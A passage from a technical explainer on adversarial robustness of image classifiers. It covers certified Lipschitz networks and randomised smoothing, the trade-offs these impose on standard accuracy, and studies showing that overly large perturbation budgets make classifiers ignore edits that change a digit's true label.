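| 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
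| 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |

As the constant in the table increases from 4, standard accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls. But the tightest constraint gives worse results than a constant of 4 on all three measures, because the network fits the data so poorly that it makes few correct predictions to certify.

The last row also shows that certified robustness can be far lower than the robustness measured by attacks. With a constant of 128, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 25.6, which almost no image has. Yet AutoAttack fails on nearly a third of the images at a budget three and a half times as large.

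A similar network without the constraint, trained adversarially, reached 86.99% standard accuracy and 61.88% accuracy under the same attack. Both figures are about nine to ten percentage points higher than those for a constant of 4. In this comparison, making robustness provable reduced both standard accuracy and robustness against known attacks.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent figures for Lipschitz-bounded networks. The network, also called LipNeXt, keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some features sideways or up and down. With this design, it needs little enough compute to train with up to two billion parameters. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with two earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, AOL and BRONet. All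 radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
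| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Each row is a single network tested at several radii, so certified accuracy falls from left to right only because fewer images have a large enough margin. Comparing rows shows the standard accuracy lost by tuning for a large radius. AOL's certified accuracy at 108/255 is 3.1 points higher than the smallest LipNeXt's, but its standard accuracy is almost ten points lower.

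Training data matters for certified defences, as it does for adversarial training. Without generated images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised standard accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radii of 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised all of the larger network's standard and certified accuracy figures. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

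The largest LipNeXt network has a standard accuracy of 92.7%, about two points below the 94.78% of the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench. The gap would probably be larger if LipNeXt had not trained on generated images. Even so, certified robustness at a small radius on CIFAR-10 no longer requires a very inaccurate classifier.

Certification reduces standard accuracy much more on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained one version of their two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 36/255 and another for a radius of 1, the usual radius for testing randomised smoothing.

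| Radius for training and testing | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The larger radius lowers standard accuracy by 16 points, even though a perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by less than 1/255 of its range.

Robustness at this radius does not seem to require losing so much standard accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments that varied only the training budget, a wide ResNet adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 had 73.41% standard accuracy, about 32 points more than LipNeXt. The two networks differ in many ways, and nobody has proved that the ResNet is robust, but most of LipNeXt's loss in accuracy probably comes from making its robustness provable.

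Larger networks may recover some of the lost standard accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The smaller network's low standard accuracy was therefore not due only to certification.

These figures also depend on the software computing L correctly. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier whose flaws let it report 98.42% of MNIST test images as certified, although attacks within the stated radius succeeded. A common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. They also point out that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the process.

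### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If most noisy copies of a picture are classified as a horse, a small change to the original can't alter that majority, because the noisy copies of the changed picture largely overlap with those of the original.

The noise usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, gives the certified ℓ2 radius as

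(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer, p_B is the share that receive the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability function Φ used earlier. The method can't compute these shares exactly, so it estimates them from a sample, using a cautiously low value for p_A and a cautiously high one for p_B. If all the other copies receive the runner-up answer, the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

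With σ = 0.5, the simplified radius is 0.13 when 60% of the noisy copies agree, 0.64 when 90% agree and 1.16 when 99% agree. Even complete agreement gives a limited radius, because the sample is finite. The maximum is about 3.8σ for the usual 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*), so a large radius requires strong noise.

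Strong noise also hides the details that distinguish similar classes. On pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 means that a typical value moves by about 128 steps out of 255. At this noise level, the classifier has to recognise CIFAR-10 images under noise with a typical ℓ2 size of nearly 28, while the certified radius is at most 1.9. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the agreement for an image from 90% to 74%, its certified radius stays at about 0.64.

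Training on noisy images helps, but Sun and colleagues report that between 20% and 50% of CIFAR-10 images still received the correct label on fewer than half of their noisy copies. They count these images as errors, which puts standard accuracy between 50% and 80%.

Smoothing involves much the same conflict as a Lipschitz bound because it indirectly imposes such a bound. Brau and colleagues explain that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of each class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Increasing the noise level σ therefore has a similar effect to lowering L.

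Certification by smoothing takes a lot of computation. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) labelled every pixel of street scenes with a Lipschitz-bounded network. It produced certificates about 600 times as fast as smoothing did, with comparable guarantees.

Some recent smoothing methods replace most of the sampling with a formula. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. These results can't be compared with LipNeXt's, because an ℓ1 radius covers fewer perturbations than an ℓ2 radius of the same size.

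The new method also treats the network as locally linear when it calculates the effect of noise. Real networks are only approximately linear, so the result is a guarantee only if the calculation accounts for the approximation error. The method's accuracy barely falls when the radius grows sixfold, which is a reason for caution.

### Which images gain and lose?

Researchers often rank smoothed classifiers by average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun and colleagues show that this measure favours easy images. With σ = 1, raising the agreement on an image from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising the agreement on a difficult image from 0% to 76% adds the same amount to the average, although it also corrects a wrong prediction.

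A classifier that ignores its input can even score higher on this measure than one that gets every image right. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes, and one classifier always gives the same answer. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image and σ = 1, its radius is 3.8 on half the images and zero on the others, an average of 1.9. A second classifier labels 90% of each image's noisy copies correctly. It therefore gets every image right, but its average radius is only about 1.28.

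Real training methods show a milder form of this problem. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared ordinary training on noisy images with methods that achieve a larger average radius. Those methods increased the number of images whose noisy copies were almost all classified correctly, but also the number whose noisy copies were almost all misclassified. Ordinary training on noisy images had the highest standard accuracy, and the other methods did better only at larger radii.

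The researchers also measured how strongly each image influenced the network's parameters during training. Training on noisy images alone gave easy images less than half as much influence as hard ones. CAT-RS, which had the largest average radius in this comparison, gave easy images more than four times as much influence as hard ones. The average radius was 0.56 with noisy images alone and 0.76 with CAT-RS.

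To test whether neglecting hard images could by itself explain such progress, they modified the simple method to neglect them deliberately. The modified method discarded hard images during training, sampled easy ones more often, and chose noise that pushed agreement on the easy ones closer to 100%. It achieved the highest average radius yet reported on CIFAR-10, which is strong evidence that the average can rise while performance worsens on images the classifier already finds difficult.

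Lipschitz-bounded networks may redistribute accuracy in a similar way. At a radius of 108/255, AOL certifies 68% of the CIFAR-10 images it classifies correctly and the smallest LipNeXt certifies 56%, but AOL classifies far fewer images correctly. Brau and colleagues describe training losses for these networks as ways to divide a limited amount of margin among images. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margin is already large enough, which leaves more capacity for the others.

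### A constant prediction can be wrong

A certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every input within the radius. It doesn't prove that the answer is right, even for the original image. If a network misclassifies a horse as a deer with a certified radius of 0.5, it is guaranteed to make the same mistake for every perturbation up to that size. Certified accuracy counts such images as errors because the predictions don't match the dataset's labels, but a user with a new photograph has no label to compare with the prediction.

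The guarantee also covers edits within the radius that change the correct label. Because the prediction can't change, the guarantee proves that the classifier will get the edited image wrong, as has happened with a certified digit classifier. When an attack fails, the network might still classify such an edit correctly, but a valid certificate rules that out.

Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, which no current method provides. Better bounds can't supply it, because all three methods use only the network and the size of the perturbation. A classifier that always outputs "3" has a valid certificate of unlimited radius for every image, and on a test set where all ten digits are equally common, its certified accuracy is 10% at any perturbation budget.

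## What goes wrong when the perturbation budget is too large?

If the budget is too large, an adversarially trained or certified classifier may ignore edits that change the true label. Researchers first described this kind of failure in networks that had not been trained to be robust.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that networks make errors both because they are too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and because they are too invariant to changes that do. Most earlier work on adversarial examples had covered only sensitivity.

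To study invariance, they built an ImageNet classifier that can also run backwards. Unlike an ordinary network, it keeps all the information in the picture, as 1,000 class scores and a long list of other numbers that aren't used in the prediction. They combined two pictures as follows.

1. They took the class scores of one picture and the remaining numbers of another.
2. They ran the network backwards on this combination, which produced a new picture.
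3. By construction, the network gives the new picture exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first one.

The new picture looked like the second one, so an image's visible content could change completely without changing any of the network's class scores. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the result. The researchers found the same weakness in an ordinary ResNet-152, although they could match its scores only approximately.

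"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes much of the problem to the usual training loss. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, using others barely lowers the loss. In one test, each MNIST training digit was given an extra pixel whose position revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training data but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits, which lacked the extra pixel. A loss that discourages a network from leaving class information unused reduced an invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%.

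Jacobsen and colleagues define an invariance-based adversarial example as an input changed by any amount so that its true label differs from the original's but its activations at a chosen layer stay the same. The later definition by Tramèr and colleagues limits the size of the change but requires only the final prediction to stay the same. Matching predictions is a weaker requirement than matching activations, because two pictures with very different activations can get the same prediction.

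Without a size limit, one misclassified input can be an example of either error, depending on which input was perturbed to reach it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies a task with two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier must identify which sphere a point is on, but it leaves out some of the coordinates when it computes the point's distance from the centre.

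Suppose there are three coordinates and the classifier ignores the third. The point (1, 0, 0.83) is 1.3 from the centre, so it lies on the outer sphere, but the classifier computes a distance of 1 and predicts "inner". Moving to this point from (1, 0, 0), on the inner sphere, changes the true label without changing the prediction. If the starting point is instead (1.3, 0, 0), on the outer sphere, the prediction changes but the true label doesn't. In the original experiment, the points have 500 coordinates, and the classifier ignores ten of them but still gets nearly 100% of ordinary test points right.

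### The smallest change that alters the label

Whether a budget is too large depends on how much an image has to change before its true label does. For an image x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues define this amount as

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

This is the size of the smallest perturbation δ after which the oracle O assigns a different class. A perturbation that only makes the image unrecognisable doesn't count, because the oracle then returns ⊥. The value depends on the norm and the image, so the same budget can be too small for one image and too large for another. Some researchers have therefore proposed a separate budget for each input.

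Any edit that makes people change their answer gives an upper limit on ε*(x), which nobody can compute for a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using an edit with an ℓ2 size of 19. In another photograph, an edit of size 22 turned a hermit crab into a strawberry. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an edit of size 19 can change every colour value in a patch of 22 × 22 pixels by 0.5, so small objects are easy to replace.

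A search guided by a robust network can find label-changing edits without replacing an object outright. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed ImageNet photographs to make a robust ResNet-50 misclassify them. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. At an ℓ2 size of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations of the same size generated with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

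The 90% figure may include some unrecognisable pictures, because participants had to choose a category even if they saw no animal. In a stricter test, the researchers aimed each perturbation at a particular new category. Participants chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. ε*(x) is therefore probably below 30 for most of these photographs. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each colour value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255.

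### Budgets below and above the limit

Suppose the pineapple edit is the smallest edit that changes the goldfinch photograph's label, so that ε*(x) is 19. Random noise of the same size would leave the label unchanged, and Tramèr and colleagues describe such noise as imperceptible.

With a budget of 10, a network can be too sensitive:

1. Every perturbation within the budget leaves a picture that is still a goldfinch, or at least not another class.
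2. The network can meet the robustness requirement without calling anything else a goldfinch.
3. The noise lies outside the budget, so the network may still misclassify the noisy goldfinch.

With a budget of 20, it has to be too invariant:

1. The budget includes both the noise and the pineapple edit.
2. A network that meets the requirement answers "goldfinch" for every image within the budget.
3. It therefore calls the pineapple a goldfinch.

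A good network may classify the noisy goldfinch correctly under the small budget, but under the large budget, any network that meets the requirement on this photograph must make an error.

Gaziv and colleagues provide some evidence that a common ImageNet budget is still too small. Their main robust network was trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, a tenth of the largest perturbation they tested on people. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a second network of this kind. So a range of perturbations fools that network but not most people.

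On CIFAR-10, budgets become too large sooner. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues consider 8/255 small enough to preserve the true label, although Bartoldson and colleagues later found exceptions. At 32/255, many attacks change the label. At 16/255, whether the label changes depends on the attack. Perturbations designed for an adversarially trained network can make a frog look partly like a deer, while those designed for an ordinary network leave it looking like a frog.

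Adversarial training labels all of these images "frog". Addepalli and colleagues compared networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255. Their results below use AutoAttack at 8/255 and GAMA, another gradient-based attack, at 16/255.

| Method | Training budget | Standard accuracy | Under attack, 8/255 | Under attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
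| PGD adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |

With PGD, doubling the budget lowered standard accuracy by 16 points and improved accuracy only against the larger attack. With TRADES, doubling the budget made the network worse on every measure, including accuracy under the larger attack. Addepalli and colleagues blame the conflict between the training labels and what the images show. This is plausible, but the conflict probably explains only part of the drop, because accuracy on ImageNet also falls as the budget grows, even at budgets far too small to change a label.

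### Why a better distance is hard to find

For the goldfinch, the noise and the pineapple edit have the same ℓ2 size, so any ℓ2 budget includes both or neither, and changing the budget can't solve the problem. Under a distance that made the pineapple edit larger than the noise, a budget could include the noise and exclude the edit.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Under an aligned distance, any two photos of goldfinches would be closer to each other than either is to a photo of a pineapple, whatever the pose, lighting or background. A single exception makes a distance misaligned, so ℓ2 distance and the other simple norms clearly fail to meet this definition for photographs.

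Building an aligned distance is provably as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a perfect classifier would need only one labelled picture of each class, or a thousand pictures for ImageNet. A new goldfinch would always be closer to the stored goldfinch than to any other stored picture, so the nearest stored picture would always have the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance that is 0 when two images have the same class and 1 when they don't.

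This lemma means researchers can't expect to find a perfect distance first and then use it to train a perfect classifier. But it doesn't show how hard it is to build a distance that is right most of the time, or how much such a distance would help. Alignment is also a much stronger condition than robust training requires. A distance might be large between two goldfinches in different poses and still be correctly larger for the pineapple edit than for the noise. For training, the distance mainly has to be reliable for small changes to each training image.

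Addepalli and colleagues used such an imperfect distance, LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look by comparing the activations they produce in a network. With an ordinary network, LPIPS couldn't separate attacks that changed the label from attacks that didn't, but with an adversarially trained network it could. They used it to generate large perturbations that mostly preserve the label. For attacks likely to change the label, they trained the classifier towards a mixture of its predictions on the original image and on a more strongly perturbed copy. They report better results than earlier methods at budgets of both 8/255 and 16/255, so an imperfect distance can still be useful.

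### Why overly robust models can score well

A model that is robust beyond ε*(x) misclassifies some edited images but can still do very well on a test set. For example, a digit classifier can undo most small perturbations by first rounding every pixel to black or white. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that this rounding can also make a 1 and a 4 identical. If someone turned a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes at 45% of full brightness, a person could read the new digit, but rounding would erase the strokes. The MNIST test set doesn't expose this weakness because its digits are nearly black and white.

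A model can fit its training data even with too large a budget, as long as images of different classes are more than twice that budget apart. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images of different classes were 0.737 apart in ℓ∞ distance, which is far enough for a budget of 0.3. An edit of that size can change the label of some digits, but the dataset doesn't contain the edited digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an unlimited supply of MNIST images might not contain them, because the dataset's creators centred and straightened the digits.

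Fitting the training data doesn't explain why such models also do well on new test images. They can do so only if the data contains overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive perturbations large enough to change the true label. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than half the scale is fairly good evidence that a digit is an 8, even after an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.4. It is presumably very weak evidence for handwritten digits in general, because people use both thick and thin pens.

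Tramèr and colleagues constructed a task to study this effect, based on the one by Tsipras and colleagues. The true label is +1 or −1, and the input has these features:

- The first feature, x₁, is half the label, so it is +0.5 or −0.5. The oracle uses only its sign.
- The second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.
- Many further features are each weakly related to the label.

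The number k describes how noisy the data are. In the wider population, k might be 100, so x₂ would match the label only 50.5% of the time. Researchers usually remove atypical examples when they collect a dataset, which the model represents by reducing k to 1 + α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label in (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%, of the cleaned examples.

Suppose an input has the label +1, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.99. The attacker can lower x₁ to −0.49, which changes the true label to −1, because ε*(x) is only 0.5. But the attacker can't lower x₂ below 0.01, so its sign can't change. A classifier that uses only x₂ still predicts +1, which is now wrong but counts as correct in robust accuracy.

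The table compares this classifier with one that uses only x₁, and leaves out the few labelling mistakes that the full model includes.

| Feature used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.99 | Agreement with the true label after the worst edit, ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| x₂ | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.4, the classifier that uses x₁ is better on every measure. At 0.99, its robust accuracy drops to zero, although it gives the right answer on every edited input. The classifier that uses x₂ keeps its robust accuracy of 95.5%, even though an attacker can always make it disagree with the oracle. Anyone choosing by robust accuracy at this budget would therefore pick the wrong classifier.

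Cleaning the data makes this mistake hard to detect because researchers usually take the test set from the same cleaned dataset as the training set, where x₂ works almost as well as x₁. On the wider population, the classifier that uses x₂ would be right only 50.5% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test on that population would reveal the mistake.

If researchers know that x₂ has nothing to do with the task, they can replace it with random values during training and testing. x₂ then matches the label only half the time and no longer helps predict it. If they also randomise the weak features, x₁ is the only useful feature left. At a budget of 0.99, an attacker can move x₁ to zero from either side, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%. The low score then shows that the budget is too large, and a budget below 0.5 would lead to the correct classifier.

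Real data are harder because the irrelevant features aren't labelled as such. Rotating and shifting the training digits helped in experiments on MNIST, but it didn't remove the excessive invariance of networks trained with large budgets.

Tramèr and colleagues also claim that ordinary training on the cleaned data gives a fragile classifier, because the most accurate one relies partly on the many weak features. Their model doesn't seem to support this. Once x₁ is known, the other features add no information about the label, so the most accurate classifier can use x₁ alone, and small perturbations can't change the sign of x₁. They mention a version in which x₁ is hard to learn, which might avoid the problem. The argument about overly robust features holds whether or not this claim does.

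### Predictions and internal representations

Some evidence seems to show that adversarial training makes networks less invariant to meaningful changes. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared the representations (the activations in the layer just before the class scores) of ordinary and robust ResNet-50 networks. They altered one photograph until its representation was as close as possible to that of a second, unrelated photograph.

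Researchers altered one photograph to give it nearly the same representation in a network as a second photograph. The altered photograph could still look like the first when the network was an ordinary one, but it came to resemble the second when the network was robust. When the researchers allowed only small pixel changes, they could still match the representations in the ordinary network but not in the robust one. Pictures with similar representations in a robust network therefore tend to look similar to people too.

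This is consistent with the argument about large budgets, because a representation can change while the prediction stays the same. Suppose a network gives a handwritten 3 a score of 6 for "3" and 1 for "5". A small edit turns the digit into a 5, and the scores change to 3.5 and 3. The network has responded to the edit, but its answer is still "3". Tramèr and colleagues also say that a budget that is too large forces errors in the predictions but implies nothing about the layers before them.

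Both effects could have the same cause. If small pixel changes barely affect the representation, an attacker can't use them to imitate the representation of an unrelated picture. But a small edit that changes the true label may also affect the representation too little to change the prediction.

Salvatore and colleagues also found that robustness reduces one kind of invariance. The images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary network, but only about 250 for the most robust ones. When the researchers sampled these images at random, nearly all looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. The comparison may exaggerate the improvement because it requires 90% confidence from every network. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even when they are correct, so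 this threshold excludes more of the images they would assign to the class.

In other experiments, robust networks kept the same prediction after large, meaningful changes to the image. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) changed one photograph into another in small steps while keeping the network's confidence in the original class high.

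1. They found the direction from the current image, such as a goose, towards a target image, such as a dog.
2. They removed the part of that direction that would change the network's confidence in "goose".
3. They took a small step in the remaining direction and added a slight correction to raise the confidence again.
4. They repeated this until the image was close to the dog, or stopped if the confidence fell too far.

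The final images looked almost the same as their targets for both an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, although the robust network's images sometimes kept faint traces of the original. Both networks still confidently predicted the original image's class, and their confidence stayed high along the straight line between the original and the final image.

These results are compatible with those of Engstrom and colleagues, because keeping the confidence in one class high is much easier than matching a whole representation. They don't isolate the effect of too large a budget, since the ordinary network behaved in much the same way and the edits had no size limit. As with the point between the two spheres, the type of error depends on the starting point. The final image is an invariance error relative to the original goose but a sensitivity error relative to the nearly identical photograph of a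 dog.

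## Do robust digit classifiers miss changes that people see?

Robust classifiers of handwritten digits do miss changes that people see. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues edited MNIST images until people read them as different digits. Every robust classifier they tested missed more of these changes than an ordinary network did, though the ordinary network also missed many.

MNIST represents photographs poorly because its pixels are nearly all black or white and its classes are far apart. But Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large perturbations. The usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. Some networks kept more than 90% accuracy under attack at that budget, and many researchers considered the problem nearly solved.

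### Turning an 8 into a 3

Nobody can compute the smallest edit that changes a digit's true label, so Tramèr and colleagues approximated it by moving each digit towards a similar-looking digit of another class. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the method works as follows.

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits.
2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. People should still read each one as the same digit.
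3. Find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In one example this is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels whose brightness differs by more than half the scale, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model of digits to estimate how plausible each result is.

The 8 in this example differs from a 3 in three clusters of pixels, and changing one cluster is enough to turn it into a 3. Changing one of the others would only add unnecessary pixels at the bottom. Choosing among the clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the edits that fooled people changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

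The simpler ℓ∞ version picks a suitable target class, such as a 7 or a 4 for an image of a 1, and moves every pixel as far towards a target image of that class as the budget allows. At a budget of 0.4, a black pixel that should turn white only reaches 0.4, and a white pixel that should turn black only falls to 0.6. The new strokes are therefore fainter than what remains of the old ones, which probably explains why this method changed fewer people's answers than the ℓ0 method.

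One of the researchers also edited 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

None of these methods uses the classifier under test, so one set of labelled images could serve for every classifier, which helps because human labels are expensive. But the edits don't target any classifier's particular weaknesses, so a tailored attack might find more errors.

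### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, 50 unaltered and 50 edited. They all gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two, so careless labelling can't explain much of their disagreement about the edited digits.

Tramèr and colleagues counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new digit.

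| Edit | Edits that changed people's answer |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Some of these figures seem to use a looser rule than the 70% threshold. For the 100 ℓ0 edits, the paper reports 55 with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107. An earlier version of the study, published by Jacobsen and colleagues in 2019, gives 48 instead of 55 in its text, which brings the total to 100. Its text also gives 14 successes for the automatic ℓ∞ edits at 0.3, but its table lists 21%. The tables probably count every edit for which a new digit was the most common answer, which is the rule both papers use to select images for testing classifiers.

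At a budget of 0.3, editing by hand worked only slightly better than the automatic method. At 0.4, hand edits changed people's answers more than twice as often as automatic ones, so the automatic method missed most of the possible label changes. The editor knew the purpose of the study, but other people judged the results, and a claim of robustness covers every edit within the budget, whoever makes it.

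### How often classifiers agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested six classifiers on the automatic edits that had changed people's answers. One was an undefended ResNet-18. Two were trained with PGD, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and the other with an ℓ2 budget of 2. ℓ0 Sparse uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. ABS (analysis by synthesis) has a generative model of each digit and predicts the digit whose model best reproduces the image. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white.

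All six classifiers matched people's labels on 99% of unaltered digits. The table shows how often they matched the new labels that people gave to the edited digits.

| Classifier | ℓ0 edits | ℓ∞ edits, 0.3 | ℓ∞ edits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ℓ2 PGD | 27% | 5% | 19% |

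The undefended network's labels matched people's most often on all three kinds of edit, but it still missed two thirds of the changes at 0.3 and about half of those at 0.4. Ordinary training on nearly black-and-white digits may do little to make a network sensitive to faint strokes.

A high robustness score can hide these errors. Binary-ABS had 60% robust accuracy under attack at 0.4, meaning it kept the original label for 60% of the test images. When edits at the same budget changed people's answers, it agreed with people only 8% of the time.

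Classifiers agreed with people less often at a budget of 0.3 than at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues explain that edits that change people's answers within the smaller budget alter the image less, so they are less likely to change a classifier's prediction.

The samples are small. If the test images are those counted in the success rates, the ℓ0 column covers 55 images and the two ℓ∞ columns cover 21 and 37. On that assumption, at 0.3 the undefended network got about 7 of 21 images right and the ℓ∞ PGD network got about 0. Chance alone is unlikely to produce that difference, but ℓ0 Sparse and ABS differ by only one image.

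The comparison also can't isolate the effect of robustness, because the classifiers differ in design. The ℓ2 PGD network is less robust than Binary-ABS to attacks that change 25 pixels, with a robust accuracy of 40% compared with 63%, yet it agreed with people less often on the ℓ0 edits. The ℓ∞ PGD network has no robustness to those attacks, but its agreement with people was 24 points below the undefended network's.

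The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended network. The one that Jacobsen and colleagues used in 2019 agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 edits and none of the ℓ∞ edits at 0.3. ABS and the ℓ∞ PGD network did slightly better on the ℓ0 edits, and no classifier could do worse than zero on the ℓ∞ edits. The 2019 paper's results therefore only partly supported its claim that robust classifiers are more vulnerable than undefended ones.

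### Training with smaller budgets

Tramèr and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment, training networks of the same design and changing only the budget. One series used ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and another used ℓ1 budgets from 0 to 15 as a substitute for training against ℓ0 attacks. In both series, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the successful edits.

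Even networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 missed more label changes than an undefended network. The argument about overly large budgets doesn't predict this, because few digits are likely to change label within 0.1; even at 0.3, editing by hand changed the label of only about a quarter of them. These networks could have been robust within their budgets and still recognised the larger changes, but training made them worse at recognising those changes.

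The next table shows how the ℓ∞ networks performed under ordinary PGD attacks, with the original labels counted as correct.

| Training budget | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Adversarially trained networks lose most of their robustness beyond the training budget but remain excessively invariant. A network trained at 0.2 has almost no protection against PGD at 0.3, yet it misses more label-changing edits at 0.3 and above than an undefended network does. This may be because the network learns to give faint strokes less weight. It would then miss a faint new stroke, but an attacker could still fool it by changing many pixels at once.

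A smaller training budget therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues present this experiment's agreement rates only as curves, so the size of the effect at small budgets is less certain than its direction.

### A certified classifier that gets edited digits wrong

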